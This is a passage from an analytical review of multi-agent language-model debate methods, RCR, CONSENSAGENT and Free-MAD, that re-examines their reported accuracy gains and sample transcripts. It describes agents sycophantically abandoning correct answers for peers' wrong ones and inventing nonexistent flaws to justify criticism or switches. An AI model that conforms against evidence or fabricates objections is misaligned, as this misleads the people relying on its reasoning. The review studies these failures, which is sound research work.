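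On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten had used unrelated arguments, while the six had reasoned alike, so votes shifted towards the six and the right answer won by 8.94 votes to 7.06.

Sakai and colleagues work out when this happens, assuming that all the groups on a side behave alike. Let $k$ groups favour the majority answer and $m$ the minority answer, with $n$ groups in total. Let $r_A$ be the ratio of the vote that a majority group passes on to the vote that it keeps, and $\lambda_A$ the share of the passed-on part that goes to the minority side. With $r_B$ and $\lambda_B$ defined in the same way for minority groups, the minority answer wins when

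$$n\,(r_A\lambda_A - r_B\lambda_B) > k - m$$

In the philosophy question, the left side is about 5.4 and the right side is 4. The formula predicted the winner on 96.5% of the contested questions it covered, but it doesn't show which answer is correct. If a model is consistent when it is wrong and hesitant when it is right, delegation moves votes towards the wrong answer.

On 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, delegation scored 42.2% and the majority vote 40.7%. On the 8,099 questions where fewer than 12 groups agreed, only delegation was right 366 times and only the majority vote was right 185 times, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

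However, the majority vote in this comparison counts 16 groups instead of 128 answers, and it treats every tie as wrong. Suppose nine groups each split five to three in favour of the same wrong answer, while all eight answers in each of the other seven groups are right. The wrong answer wins nine groups to seven, but a plain count of the answers favours the right one by 83 to 45. Self-consistency normally uses that plain count, but Sakai and colleagues don't report it, so part of delegation's lead may only come from recovering information lost in the grouping.

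## Prompts that require agents to criticise each other

A decision rule can only choose among the agents' final answers. Requiring criticism is meant to improve those answers by making agents look for specific errors in each other's reasoning before they keep or change their own answers. A general appeal to accuracy doesn't seem to be enough. Wynn and colleagues promised agents points for correct answers, but this didn't significantly reduce how often the agents abandoned correct ones.

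### A useful objection and an invented one

Suppose a shop takes 25% off an $80 coat, then 10% off the reduced price. Two of three agents add the discounts, take 35% off $80 and answer $52. The third takes off $20, then 10% of the remaining $60, and correctly answers $54.

A majority vote returns $52, the answer two of the three agents gave. In an ordinary debate, the third agent sees that it is outnumbered and may switch. If it has to check the others' steps first, it can object that they took the second discount from $80 and not, as the question requires, from the reduced price. The other two can check this one step against the question without comparing two whole solutions, and the third agent has a reason to keep its minority answer.

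Required criticism also makes unexplained changes easier to spot. If the third agent changes its answer to $52 without naming a mistake in its own working, readers of the transcript can see that it gave no reason. But a stated reason may not be the real one, since a model can adopt the popular answer and then make up an error to justify the change.

Now suppose that two agents answer $54 and one answers $52. The agent with $52 has to criticise the others, so it writes that shops always calculate discounts from the listed price and that the second discount should be $8. The question says otherwise, but the objection looks like a valid one because it names a step and supplies a corrected number. If either of the other agents accepts it, the majority changes from right to wrong.

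Requiring agents to find a set number of flaws makes them more likely to invent some. Suppose two of three agents have correct solutions, and each agent must find a flaw in both of its peers' solutions. Four of the six criticisms will then target correct solutions, and the agents will have to invent them unless those solutions contain some harmless slip.

Compulsory objections are also less informative. Suppose agents that are free to approve a solution object to 80% of wrong solutions and 30% of right ones. An agent that is 80% sure of its answer should then be only 60% sure after one objection. If the prompt forces an objection every time, the fact that a peer objected is no evidence about whether the answer is right, and the objection is useful only if agents can judge its content.

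### Reflect-Critique-Refine

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, developed a criticism prompt after finding that agents often gave up correct answers for a peer's confident wrong one. They also noticed that agents preferred longer explanations even when the logic was weak. The ordinary prompt, from Du and colleagues, shows each agent the other solutions and asks for an updated answer. The replacement, called Reflect-Critique-Refine or RCR, has three stages:

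1. Reflect: the agent states why its current answer could be wrong.
2. Critique: it examines exactly two peers' explanations and names a specific flaw in each, or a step it can't verify.
3. Refine: it may change its answer only if it adds at least one new reasoning step.

The debate stops as soon as all the agents agree. If they still disagree after the last round, the majority answer wins.

Taken literally, the third rule would stop an agent from simply accepting a correct argument. In the coat example, an agent that accepts the $54 solution has nothing new to add, because every step it needs is already in the transcript.

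However, the prompts in the paper's appendix are much milder than this description. The agent has to analyse all the solutions, including its own, and "identify any errors in reasoning". It can then defend its answer, explain and correct its mistake, or explain why it agrees with a peer. The prompts don't require two criticisms or a new reasoning step. If the experiment used these prompts, it put less pressure on agents to invent flaws but didn't test the full three-stage procedure.

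Srivastava and colleagues argue that a phrase like "identify any errors" helps because it makes a model more likely to write words such as "mistake" or "step X is wrong". Those words could start a useful check, but they could equally be a false alarm, since the phrase makes them more likely even when the step is correct.

### What the prompt did before any training

The researchers compared the two prompts with eight models, from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-4o. The tasks were GSM8K, GSM-Plus (2,400 altered versions of GSM8K problems, designed to be harder) and ARC-Challenge (1,172 difficult school science questions). They report that RCR raised the accuracy of three-agent debate by an average of 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.7 on GSM-Plus and 0.7 on ARC-Challenge.

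These averages are biased towards RCR because each open model's RCR score is the best of five temperature settings, while the appendix reports only one setting for the ordinary prompt. With RCR, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored best on all three benchmarks at temperature 0, where its three copies almost always gave identical answers, so its reported gain from criticism comes from runs in which the copies had almost nothing to criticise.

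The appendix has enough data to compare the two prompts more fairly, using nine open models at the same high temperature. It lists two agents for the ordinary debates, but the main chart lists three, so the table below compares them with both two-agent and three-agent RCR debates.

| Average change from the RCR prompt (points) | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported, best RCR setting | +1.9 | +3.7 | +0.7 |
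| Same setting, two RCR agents | −1.0 | +2.1 | −1.1 |
| Same setting, three RCR agents | +0.3 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

Only the GSM-Plus gain holds up, and much of it probably does not come from criticism. The next table shows GSM-Plus accuracy in percent for five of the models. The "no debate" column gives results for three RCR agents run at temperature 0, which changed almost none of their answers.

| Model | One agent | No debate | Ordinary debate | Best RCR debate | Independent vote of three |
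|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 53.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8 | 67.4 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 64.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 63.4 | 69.2 | 65.8 | 70.3 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6 | 73.6 | 69.7 | 75.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 61.0 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 60.9 |

Three identical answers should score the same as one, yet they scored about five points higher than the single agent. They also beat ordinary debate with all five models here and with seven of the nine overall. Temperature may explain part of this, but the researchers may also have generated or read the answers differently between runs.

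Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-14B scored 77.3% with two agents, between 72% and 74% with three to six, and 78.1% with seven. There is no obvious reason for a third agent to lower the score by five points and a seventh to restore it.

The best RCR debate added 6.4 points to the "no debate" score for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 1.1 to 2.2 points for the other four models. These gains may come partly from voting over more varied answers.

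The counts of changed answers also suggest a small effect. Across the nine models on GSM-Plus, two agents with the ordinary prompt changed 3,676 answers from wrong to right and 1,949 from right to wrong, a net gain of 1,727. With RCR at the same temperature, the counts were 3,255 and 1,463, a net gain of 1,792. If the ordinary debates really had two agents, RCR mainly made agents change their answers less often.

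### Less copying, by one measure

Srivastava and colleagues report that RCR cut the average sycophancy rate on GSM-Plus from 0.28 to 0.13. They conclude that with RCR, agents change their answers only when they can state a new reasoning step.

The rate's definition is unclear. In an earlier version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues defined it as the fraction of agents that switch to a peer's wrong answer without adding new reasoning, but they also described 0.28 as the share of debates with sycophantic rounds. In the published appendix, they count agents that abandon their own answer for a peer's, whether or not the peer is right, and report up to 3.78 cases per question. These figures are on such a different scale that they can't be used to check the fall from 0.28 to 0.13.

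Under the earlier definition, the prompt could lower the sycophancy rate without making agents less willing to follow each other. In the coat example, an agent that drops its correct answer, copies $52 and adds the false claim that "shops always discount the listed price" no longer counts as sycophantic, because it has supplied new reasoning.

The researchers don't report checking whether the errors that agents named were real. They treat many corrections and few losses as a sign that correct reasoning prevailed, but a bad objection can also lead to a right answer. For example, if someone told the agents that answered $52 that percentages above 30 can't be added, they might drop their method and copy the answer $54. This would count as a correction even though the objection was false.

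A better test would give agents a mix of correct solutions and solutions with a planted error. Researchers could then count how often agents find the planted error, how often they report a flaw in a correct solution, and how often other agents accept each kind of objection.

### RCR compared with an independent vote

The appendix also reports a vote over three independent answers, for nine models on five benchmarks. At the default temperature, the vote scored higher than three-agent RCR debate in 24 of the 45 comparisons, debate scored higher in 19, and two were ties. Debate did best on GSM-Plus, where it scored higher for six of the nine models. But for most of those models, the vote there scored lower than even the runs with no debate, so the two methods may not have been scored the same way.

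The vote did best on CommonsenseQA, where it won seven of nine comparisons. It also beat the debate by 19 points on GSM8K with Mistral 7B (56.9% against 37.8%). That gap is so large that answer formats may again be responsible.

The debates use more compute than the vote, though for strong models the gap is smaller than usual. RCR debates end immediately when the first answers match, so Qwen2.5-7B averaged about half a round on GSM-Plus, or roughly 4.5 model calls per question, compared with three for the vote. Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged more than three rounds, or nearly 13 calls, and its debates scored 25.0% against 30.5% for the vote. These counts don't include the extra tokens that debating agents read.

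### The prompt is not the training

The paper's best-known result, an average gain of 8.92 points on GSM-Plus, is the difference between a single model trained on debate answers and the original model, each answering alone. To train it, Srivastava and colleagues ran RCR debates on a set of questions and treated each debate's final answer as correct, without checking it against the real one. The model then generated eight responses to each question and was rewarded for matching the debate's answer, with smaller rewards for format and brevity.

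The training gain doesn't measure how much the criticism helped. Measuring that would require training a second copy of the model on answers from ordinary debates and a third on answers from an independent vote. The gain may also be inflated, because it is measured from the same single-agent scores that were about five points below those of the "no debate" runs.

One of their tests suggests that much of the useful training material involved no criticism. A model trained on all the questions scored 4.4 points higher on average than one trained only on questions that led to at least one round of criticism. The added questions were those on which the agents had agreed from the start, though the gain was partly due to the larger amount of training data.

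### Rewriting the question when agents copy each other

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, tried rewriting the question instead of requiring agents to criticise each other. Their system does this when it detects signs during a debate that agents are copying each other or getting stuck.

They first studied ordinary debates between two agents of the same family but different size or training, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The agents exchanged answers, explanations and confidence for up to five rounds, and a judge model checked whether their final answers matched. These are the results for the GPT pair:

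| Dataset | Task | One agent (%) | Debate (%) | Rounds | Time relative to one agent | Sycophancy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITAB | Meeting several constraints | 63 | 57 | 3.3 | 1.6× | 21.2 |
| CLUTRR | Family relationships | 32 | 46 | 3.0 | 2.3× | 42.3 |
| HotpotQA | Combining facts from a text | 34 | 47 | 2.9 | 4.5× | 30.2 |
| Ethics | Moral judgements | 73 | 77 | 2.4 | 4.3× | 29.1 |
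| GSM8K | School maths | 50 | 80 | 2.8 | 3.2× | 32.0 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 35 | 48 | 3.3 | 2.9× | 31.6 |

Debate took about three times as long as a single agent on average and was more accurate on five of the six datasets. But the single-agent score of 50% on GSM8K is hard to believe, because Srivastava and colleagues measured 94.5% for GPT-4o and 93.0% for GPT-4o-mini on the same benchmark. The low score suggests that the program misread many of the single agent's answers, so the 30-point gain from debate may partly reflect the judge reading answers better.

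The sycophancy rates don't explain where debate failed. Debate lowered accuracy only on KITAB, which had the lowest rate, and raised it by 14 points on CLUTRR, which had the highest.

Pitre and colleagues also report that when a debate ended with a wrong answer, the right one had come up in the discussion just over 20% of the time. In the other cases, no agent had proposed the right answer, so less copying could have helped only if it led an agent to a new one. When the researchers examined wrong answers and failures to agree by hand, they traced 50% to misunderstandings of the prompt, 40% to ambiguous instructions and 10% to formatting, and none to sycophancy as a separate cause.

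### Three triggers

CONSENSAGENT rewrites the question when any of three things happens:

- Stalling: most agents keep the same answers in consecutive rounds.
- Swapping: most agents exchange answers with each other. In one example, an agent correctly says that Carol is Justin's grandmother and another says she is his mother. After reading each other's answers, both switch.
- Copying: agents take over a peer's previous answer and give an explanation that is more than 80% similar to the peer's.

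For the last trigger, a program turns each explanation into a list of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and calculates their cosine similarity:

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, which usually happens when two texts use similar words or have similar meanings.

When two agents swap answers, that is good evidence that something has gone wrong, because each has rejected the answer it is persuading the other to accept. Similarity is weaker evidence because, like the ratings that Yao and colleagues used, it can't distinguish copying from understanding. An agent that copies an answer but words its explanation differently also wouldn't set off the trigger.

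The stalling trigger could also work against good criticism, because it is set off when answers stay the same, even if the agents have engaged with each other's arguments. If one agent correctly keeps $54 while two others insist on $52, the program treats the debate as stuck.

### How the rewriting works

When a trigger fires, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task reads the question and the discussion so far and writes a new prompt. Pitre and colleagues created its training examples from 150 questions in each dataset, separate from the 200 used for testing. They showed GPT-4o the agents' discussion and the correct answer, and asked it to identify three problems with the original prompt and write three improved versions. They tried each version nine times on other models and kept the one that produced the most correct answers. They then trained the rewriter on the best 100 examples from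 each dataset. During testing, the rewriter doesn't see the correct answer.

In one of their examples, agents must judge whether it is ethical to put metal pieces into a washing machine, and the expected answer is "unethical". The rewritten prompt instructs agents to consider the damage to the machine, their responsibility when using shared or expensive appliances, and whether the act reflects "negligence or ignorance with consequences". This clarifies the question but also pushes agents towards the expected answer, so accuracy may rise because the agents follow the hint, even if they are no less sycophantic.

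Pitre and colleagues report that CONSENSAGENT significantly outperformed single agents and other multi-agent methods on all six datasets while keeping debates efficient. The number of rounds stayed the same or fell, depending on the configuration. But this count excludes calls to the rewriter and the computation needed to prepare it. Testing three rewrites nine times each on 150 questions requires generating 4,050 answers per dataset before the first real debate.

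The system also makes several changes at once, and any of them could account for better answers. It adds a rewriter trained on the same kinds of questions as the test, gets help from the much stronger GPT-4o when the debaters are small Llama or Mistral models, and chooses the final answer using the agents' confidence and consistency. Better answers also don't show that the problems the rewriter learned to find were real, because the researchers selected its training examples by whether the answers came out right.

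The preliminary results don't include an independent vote. A useful control would be to give the rewritten questions to agents that haven't seen the debate and take a vote, with enough agents to use as much compute as CONSENSAGENT does in total. If the vote did as well, the improvement would come from clearer or more suggestive questions. If CONSENSAGENT still did better, the discussion after the rewrite would explain some of the improvement.

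Free-MAD, the subject of the next section, combines a criticism prompt with a new decision rule.

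## Free-MAD: debate that does not require consensus

In *FREE-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) had agents criticise each other's reasoning, then chose the final answer with a score that covers every round of the debate. "Free" means that the agents don't have to reach a consensus. The debate isn't free-form, since they have to work through a fixed list of steps. *MAD-Fact* (2025), a fact-checking system, uses the word more loosely, with "free debate" as the simplest of its three debate rules.

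Cui and colleagues use the criticism prompt because agents in ordinary debate tend to drift towards the majority answer. They use the score because a vote on the last round leaves out all earlier answers, even if most of the first answers were correct. Otherwise, Free-MAD follows the procedure of Du and colleagues.

### A prompt that forbids following the majority

After round 0, each agent receives the other agents' answers and reasoning, followed by the new prompt. It opens with a warning that malicious agents may be spreading wrong answers on purpose. The agent then has to:

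1. Set out its own reasoning and conclusion.
2. State which agents reasoned correctly and which made errors, and name the exact type of each error.
3. Check whether it has made a similar mistake itself.
4. Decide whether to change its answer, and justify the decision.

Two further rules limit when an agent may switch answers. "Majority opinion cannot be used as a basis for adoption", and an agent that can't tell for certain whether the others are right should keep its own answer.

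This prompt lets agents judge a peer's reasoning to be correct, so it puts less pressure on them to invent flaws than a prompt that demands a set number of criticisms. But it combines instructions to look for specific errors, distrust other agents, avoid using majority agreement as an argument and keep one's answer when in doubt. Testing the whole prompt can't show which of these instructions matters. The warning about malicious agents was also false in the main experiments, which had none.

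The ban on majority opinion discards some evidence, because an outvoted agent often should switch, as in the two-option example from the first section. Choi and colleagues had done the opposite, improving ordinary debate by making agents keep answers that matched the majority.

Keeping an answer when in doubt protects agents that start out right, but it also keeps the others from correcting their mistakes. Hao and colleagues tested a different way to discourage agents from adopting peers' answers, also regardless of whether those answers were right. It reduced both harmful and helpful switches, and they detected no gain in accuracy.

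Cui and colleagues describe conformity with a formula. An agent gives answer $r$ with a probability proportional to

$$P_{\text{in}}(r)\; e^{\beta S(r)}$$

where $P_{\text{in}}(r)$ is the probability it would give the answer without any influence from peers, $S(r)$ measures how well the answer matches what the peers wrote, and $\beta$ is the strength of conformity, which depends on the prompt. They don't estimate $\beta$ for any model, so the formula is more an illustration than a result.

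Suppose an agent working alone would choose the right answer, A, 60% of the time and B 40%. All three peers answer B, so let $S$ be 1 for B and 0 for A. With $\beta = 1$, the agent's chance of answering A falls to 36%. With $\beta = 0$, it stays at 60%, and with $\beta = -1$, it rises to 80%.

In the Free-MAD formula, agents are fully independent when $\beta$ is zero and avoid popular answers when it is negative, although Cui and colleagues write that a negative value pushes agents back towards their independent reasoning. If the three peers had correctly answered A, $\beta = -1$ would have lowered the agent's chance of being right from 60% to 36%. Cui and colleagues recognise that too much resistance can make agents stubborn, especially on simple tasks, and offer a second version of Free-MAD that keeps the ordinary debate prompt and changes only the decision rule.

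### Scoring every round

The program keeps a running score for each answer. In round 0, every agent adds 20 to the score of the answer it gives. In each later round $k$, an agent that keeps its answer adds $20/(k+1)$ to that answer's score. An agent that switches subtracts $25/(k+1)$ from the score of its old answer and adds $30/(k+1)$ to the score of its new one. The answer with the highest score wins, and the program breaks ties at random.

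Dividing by $k+1$ makes later rounds count less. A newly adopted answer gains 15 in round 1 but only 10 in round 2. Cui and colleagues chose this because they expect conformity to increase as agents read more text from their peers over the course of the debate.

Suppose four agents first answer A, A, A and B. In round 1, two of the agents that answered A switch to B, so the final answers are A, B, B and B.

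| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 3 × 20 = 60 | 20 |
| Two switches from A to B | −2 × 12.5 = −25 | 2 × 15 = 30 |
| One agent keeps each answer | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 45 | 60 |

B wins. A vote on the last answers would also choose B, while a vote on the first answers would choose A.

Now suppose that all four agents first answer B, and three of them switch to A.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 0 | 4 × 20 = 80 |
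| Three switches from B to A | 3 × 15 = 45 | −3 × 12.5 = −37.5 |
| One agent keeps B | – | 10 |
| Total | 45 | 52.5 |

B wins again, although only one agent still supports it. This is a good result if the debate led the other three agents away from the right answer, but a bad one if they switched from a wrong answer to the right one. Cui and colleagues criticise debates that stop too early because the right answer can appear late, even when no agent gave it at first. Yet after one round of a four-agent debate, their own score can select such a late answer over a unanimous first one only if all four agents switch.

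Trusting an answer that all agents gave at the start may still be sensible. Hao and colleagues' figures imply that when five copies of GPT-4o agreed on an MMLU-Pro question before any discussion, they were right roughly 85% of the time. But if three agents start with the same answer and all abandon it, that is some evidence against the answer, especially if each names the same error.

The outcome also depends on the weights, which Cui and colleagues chose by reasoning about how debates should work. They tested only one set because of their budget. If each first answer in the A, A, A, B example added 30 instead of 20, A would win 75 to 70.

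### What the score adds up to

Cui and colleagues present the score as a way to track how agents change their minds. When there are two possible answers, the score after one round picks the same winner as a weighted vote in which each first answer counts three times and each last answer five times. In this vote, A gets 3 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 14 and B gets 1 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 18 in the first example. In the second, A gets 3 × 5 = 15 and B gets 4 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 17.

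This weighted vote doesn't depend on which agents switched. The first example could also have reached A, B, B, B if all three A agents had switched to B and the B agent had switched to A. A would then total 37.5 and B 52.5, so B would still lead by 15 points.

After two rounds with two possible answers, the weights are nearly equal, at 31% for the first answers, 35% for those in round 1 and 34% for those in round 2. Counting all 12 answers from the four agents equally would therefore usually give the same winner. Cui and colleagues don't test such a count, so it's hard to know whether their four weights improve on it.

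When there are more than two answers, the score also favours answers that agents keep. After one round, an agent that stays with A has given it 30 points, while an agent that switches from A to B has given B 15 and A 7.5. A kept answer therefore gets twice as much support from an agent as a newly adopted one, although in that round switching adds more points to the new answer than staying adds to the old one.

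### How often a switch leads to the right answer

Cui and colleagues justify the larger reward for a switch by arguing that their agents aren't trying to agree, so an agent that changes its answer has probably found a better one. That would be a good argument if agents switched only after finding a real mistake.

Hao and colleagues' data provide a partial check, using ordinary prompts. They took MMLU-Pro questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider alone. Kept answers were right 44.7% of the time. When a copy switched, its new answer was right 37.8% of the time and its old one 23.5%. A switch was therefore better evidence against the old answer than for the new one.

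Switches were less informative when agents saw their peers' answers. Hao and colleagues found 960 cases in which an agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the others' answers. The agent moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 349 cases (36%), from the right answer to a wrong one in 295 (31%), and from one wrong answer to another in 316 (33%).

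In another 487 cases, agents switched to a peer's answer only when they could also read the peers' reasoning. Of these switches, 146 were from a wrong answer to the right one, and 166 were from the right answer to a wrong one. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that an agent persuaded by reasoning has probably found a better answer.

The value of a switch also depends on how many of the agent's peers are right. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with none right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The Free-MAD score gives a switch the same value in all these situations, because the program has no information about which peers are right.

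The criticism prompt might make switches more trustworthy than they were in these experiments. Cui and colleagues could have tested this by counting how often answers were right before and after a switch under each prompt, but they report only the accuracy of the final answers.

*DREAM* (2026) treats some switches as a warning sign instead. It records how uncertain each agent is in every round. If an agent starts confident and becomes much less certain, the system restores the agent's earlier answer before passing it to a judge. The threshold is half the standard deviation of that agent's uncertainty across the debate, so an agent whose confidence varies a lot needs a bigger change to trigger the rule. Confidence can mislead too, but the rule at least distinguishes agents that were persuaded from agents that gave in to the others.

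### Criticism and scoring tested separately

In the most useful part of their paper, Cui and colleagues combined the two debate prompts with the two decision rules, which shows how much each change contributes.

The experiments used eight benchmarks. Two come from GSM-Ranges, which puts much larger numbers into school maths problems, and two are different years of the AIME, a difficult American maths contest. The other four are MATH500, the logical fallacies questions from MMLU, yes/no questions from StrategyQA, and AICrypto, a set of multiple-choice questions about cryptography. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

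| Debate prompt and decision rule | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, vote on last answers | 54.1 | 62.7 |
| Criticism, vote on last answers | 55.7 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary debate, score | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Criticism, score | 64.4 | 70.4 |

After one round, replacing the vote with the score raised accuracy by 7.4 points in ordinary debate and by 8.7 points with the criticism prompt. Switching to the criticism prompt added only 1.7 points with voting and 3.0 with scoring. Scoring therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the 10.4-point gain from making both changes.

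Cui and colleagues report that the full system improves on the two voting baselines by 16% and 19%. These are relative gains, equivalent to 8.7 and 10.4 percentage points.

The two-round averages cover only six of the benchmarks, because they leave out the AIME. They therefore can't show how much the second round helped, since the AIME problems probably lowered the one-round averages. Each of the six benchmarks has 80 questions, so the differences are easy to express as numbers of questions:

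| Benchmark | Gain from scoring, ordinary debate | Gain from scoring, criticism | Gain from criticism, voting | Gain from criticism, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Ranges, level 4 | +10 | +4 | +6 | 0 |
| GSM-Ranges, level 6 | +4 | +6 | +2 | +4 |
| MATH500 | +6 | +9 | −4 | −1 |
| Logical fallacies | +1 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| AICrypto | +7 | +14 | −4 | +3 |
| StrategyQA | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| All 480 questions | +31 | +38 | −1 | +6 |

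Scoring helped in all 12 comparisons. The criticism prompt led to one fewer correct answer out of 480 with voting, and six more with scoring. Its effect varied between tasks, from six more correct answers on the easier GSM-Ranges set to four fewer on each of MATH500 and AICrypto. With samples this small, those differences could easily be noise.

This result only weakly supports requiring agents to criticize each other. The ordinary debate prompt with scoring produced almost the full benefit, even though it did not tell agents to resist the majority. The result also weakens the argument that changing an answer should be rewarded because the agents have examined each other's errors.

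Cui and colleagues suggest using the criticism prompt for hard maths and the ordinary prompt for logic and knowledge, where they say the ordinary version of Free-MAD consistently did better. In the two-round results, however, the two versions tied on logical fallacies and StrategyQA, and the criticism version scored higher on AICrypto. On MATH500, where they expected resistance to hold back weaker models, the criticism version got one fewer question right than the ordinary version.

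### Why counting earlier answers might help

The gain from scoring is fairly consistent, but some of it probably comes from how scoring handles ties rather than from tracking how agents reason. Most of the experiments used four agents, whose last answers can split two against two. Cui and colleagues say that breaking such ties at random, or by taking the first answer on the list, makes voting less accurate.

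On a yes/no question with one round of debate, scoring can overrule a majority vote on the last answers only if all four agents began with the same answer and three abandoned it. Otherwise, the two rules differ only when the last vote is tied, and the answer that more agents gave at the start then has the higher score.

If the last round were tied on 30% of the questions, and the first answers favoured the correct side in 70% of those ties, using them instead of a coin toss would raise accuracy by six points. The observed gains from scoring were between 6.5 and 8.7 points, so tie-breaking could explain much of them. A test with five agents, or one in which both rules broke ties in the same way, would show how much of the gain comes from something else.

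Unreadable answers could also contribute. If a program can't find an agent's last answer in the text, a last-round vote leaves that agent out, while the Free-MAD score still includes the agent's first answer at a reduced value. The criticism prompt requires a long reply in five parts, which may make the answer harder to find. Cui and colleagues don't report how often the program failed to find an answer.

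The third possibility is that the first answers were better than the last ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, discussion made the majority vote less accurate in most of the mixed groups. Cui and colleagues open their argument with an example in which the first vote is right and the last one is wrong. If this happened often, any rule that gave weight to the first answers would beat a vote on the last ones, and a vote on the first answers alone, with no debate, might do better still.

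### The missing baselines

The main results don't include an independent vote, although the program already stores every agent's first answer. A vote with the same budget as a one-round debate between four agents would count eight answers.

The omission matters because voting can be the strongest baseline for a new debate method. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), self-consistency was the strongest baseline with Qwen2.5-7B when it had the same sampling budget as debate. Ordinary debate was the strongest with Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

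Cui and colleagues also report no comparison with single agents. They say they ran one but omitted it because earlier research had already shown debate to be better. That reason is hard to accept, because debate rarely beat a single step-by-step answer in the retest by Zhang and colleagues.

A single-agent score would be especially useful here because the agents were so unequal. For six of the benchmarks, the groups combined the small, fairly old Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with the newer Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has about ten times as many parameters. The AIME groups had three agents, built from Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and the even larger DeepSeek-V3. Cui and colleagues don't say how many copies of each model they used. One answer from the stronger model might have matched the debate's result. If so, Free-MAD would mostly be limiting the harm from including the weaker one.

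Two strong and two weak agents would also be likely to tie on yes/no questions, with the strong pair on one side and the weak pair on the other. If no agent changed its answer, both answers would score 60 and the program would still have to choose at random.

The samples are small. Cui and colleagues took 80 questions from each dataset except the AIME, which they used in full. At 65% accuracy, a score on 80 questions has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Comparisons on the same questions can be more precise, but the paper gives no error margins. Cui and colleagues also say they reported outcomes "that tend toward the middle of repeated runs". This avoids picking the best run, but giving the average and spread would leave less room to choose which results to report.

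Free-MAD claims that one round of its debate matches or beats two rounds of ordinary debate while saving tokens. Its token count includes only what the agents write, not what they read, which includes the question, the other agents' solutions and the long criticism prompt. One round does use four fewer model calls than two rounds, but a vote among four independent answers would use another four fewer.

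### What happens when agents don't receive messages

Cui and colleagues also tested Free-MAD under what they call communication attacks, in which half of the agents could send messages but couldn't receive any. On four benchmarks, the accuracy of the two voting baselines fell by as much as 20%, while Free-MAD's accuracy stayed about the same and sometimes improved slightly.

An agent that receives no messages revises its answer alone. Cui and colleagues suggest that blocking messages sometimes helped because fewer wrong answers reached the agents, which is also a reason to doubt that the discussion was useful. The paper gives only the proportion blocked, but it would matter a great deal whether the blocked agents were strong or weak, because a weak agent cut off from stronger peers loses its best chance to correct a mistake.

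These attacks didn't include false messages, so they didn't test the malicious agents mentioned in the criticism prompt. Cui and colleagues list such tests as future work, including tests with instructions hidden in the text that agents read.

### Criticism in the transcripts

For each of five questions, the paper's appendix shows a response under each prompt. Cui and colleagues write that agents appeared to reason more rationally when the prompt discouraged conformity, but the examples don't support this very well.

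The first comes from GSM-Ranges, level 4. Raymond was born 158,360 years before Samantha and had a son at age 248,911. Samantha is now 343,769, and the problem is to find how many years ago the son was born. Raymond is now 343,769 + 158,360 = 502,129 years old, so his son was born 502,129 − 248,911 = 253,218 years ago.

Both prompts led to wrong answers. With the ordinary prompt, the agent subtracted 248,911 from 343,769 and got 94,858. It then subtracted 94,858 from 343,769, got 248,911 again, and noted that this matched another agent's solution.

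With the criticism prompt, the agent answered 94,858. It criticised one peer for ignoring the age difference between Raymond and Samantha, but its own answer ignores it too. It said another peer had calculated 94,858 and then added 158,360, which gives the right answer, but it rejected this solution because of a supposed error about the son's age being zero. If it described that peer's working accurately, it rejected a correct solution because of an error that did not exist, and no rule against following the majority could have prevented that.

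The level 6 example is no better, because both of the agent's answers are wrong. Erin has scored 1,213,526 points and now has 5,700,191 times as many as Sara, who has 9. (The question says "times more", but these problems normally mean "times as many".) So Erin has 51,301,719 points and had 50,088,193 before. The agent answered 51,301,808 with the ordinary prompt and 5,130,180 with the criticism prompt. In the second response, the agent noticed that a negative score made no sense but blamed the question.

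On a MATH500 question, both responses correctly said that 196 has nine divisors. With the criticism prompt, however, the agent said that a peer had counted 196 twice, though the peer had used the correct formula. The agent then concluded that there were nine divisors and not eight "because 196 is a double-counted divisor", but double counting would be a reason for a lower number.

The task in the cryptography question is to decode "HQFUBSWHG ZRUG", in which every letter has moved three places along the alphabet. It decodes to "ENCRYPTED WORD", and both responses chose that option. But the agent with the criticism prompt objected to a peer's correct decoding and argued that the second word should also be "ENCRYPTED". It still chose the correct option, contradicting its own criticism, so a researcher who checked only the answers would count this response as a success.

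The criticism prompt did better only on the StrategyQA question, which asks whether Albany in Georgia will reach 100,000 inhabitants before Albany in New York. With the ordinary prompt, the agent gave reasons why the answer was no but then wrote "True". With the criticism prompt, it wrote that it would revise its conclusion but then kept it, and answered "False", in line with its reasoning.

Five examples are too few to show how often agents invent errors, and these responses may come mostly from the weaker model. But they show that an agent can follow the required steps and still name a specific error that doesn't exist. If agents do this often, that could explain why the criticism prompt helped little in the two-by-two test.

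### The published version

A peer-reviewed version, *Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. Its abstract repeats the main claims about accuracy, cost and robustness without giving figures. There doesn't yet seem to be an independent replication.

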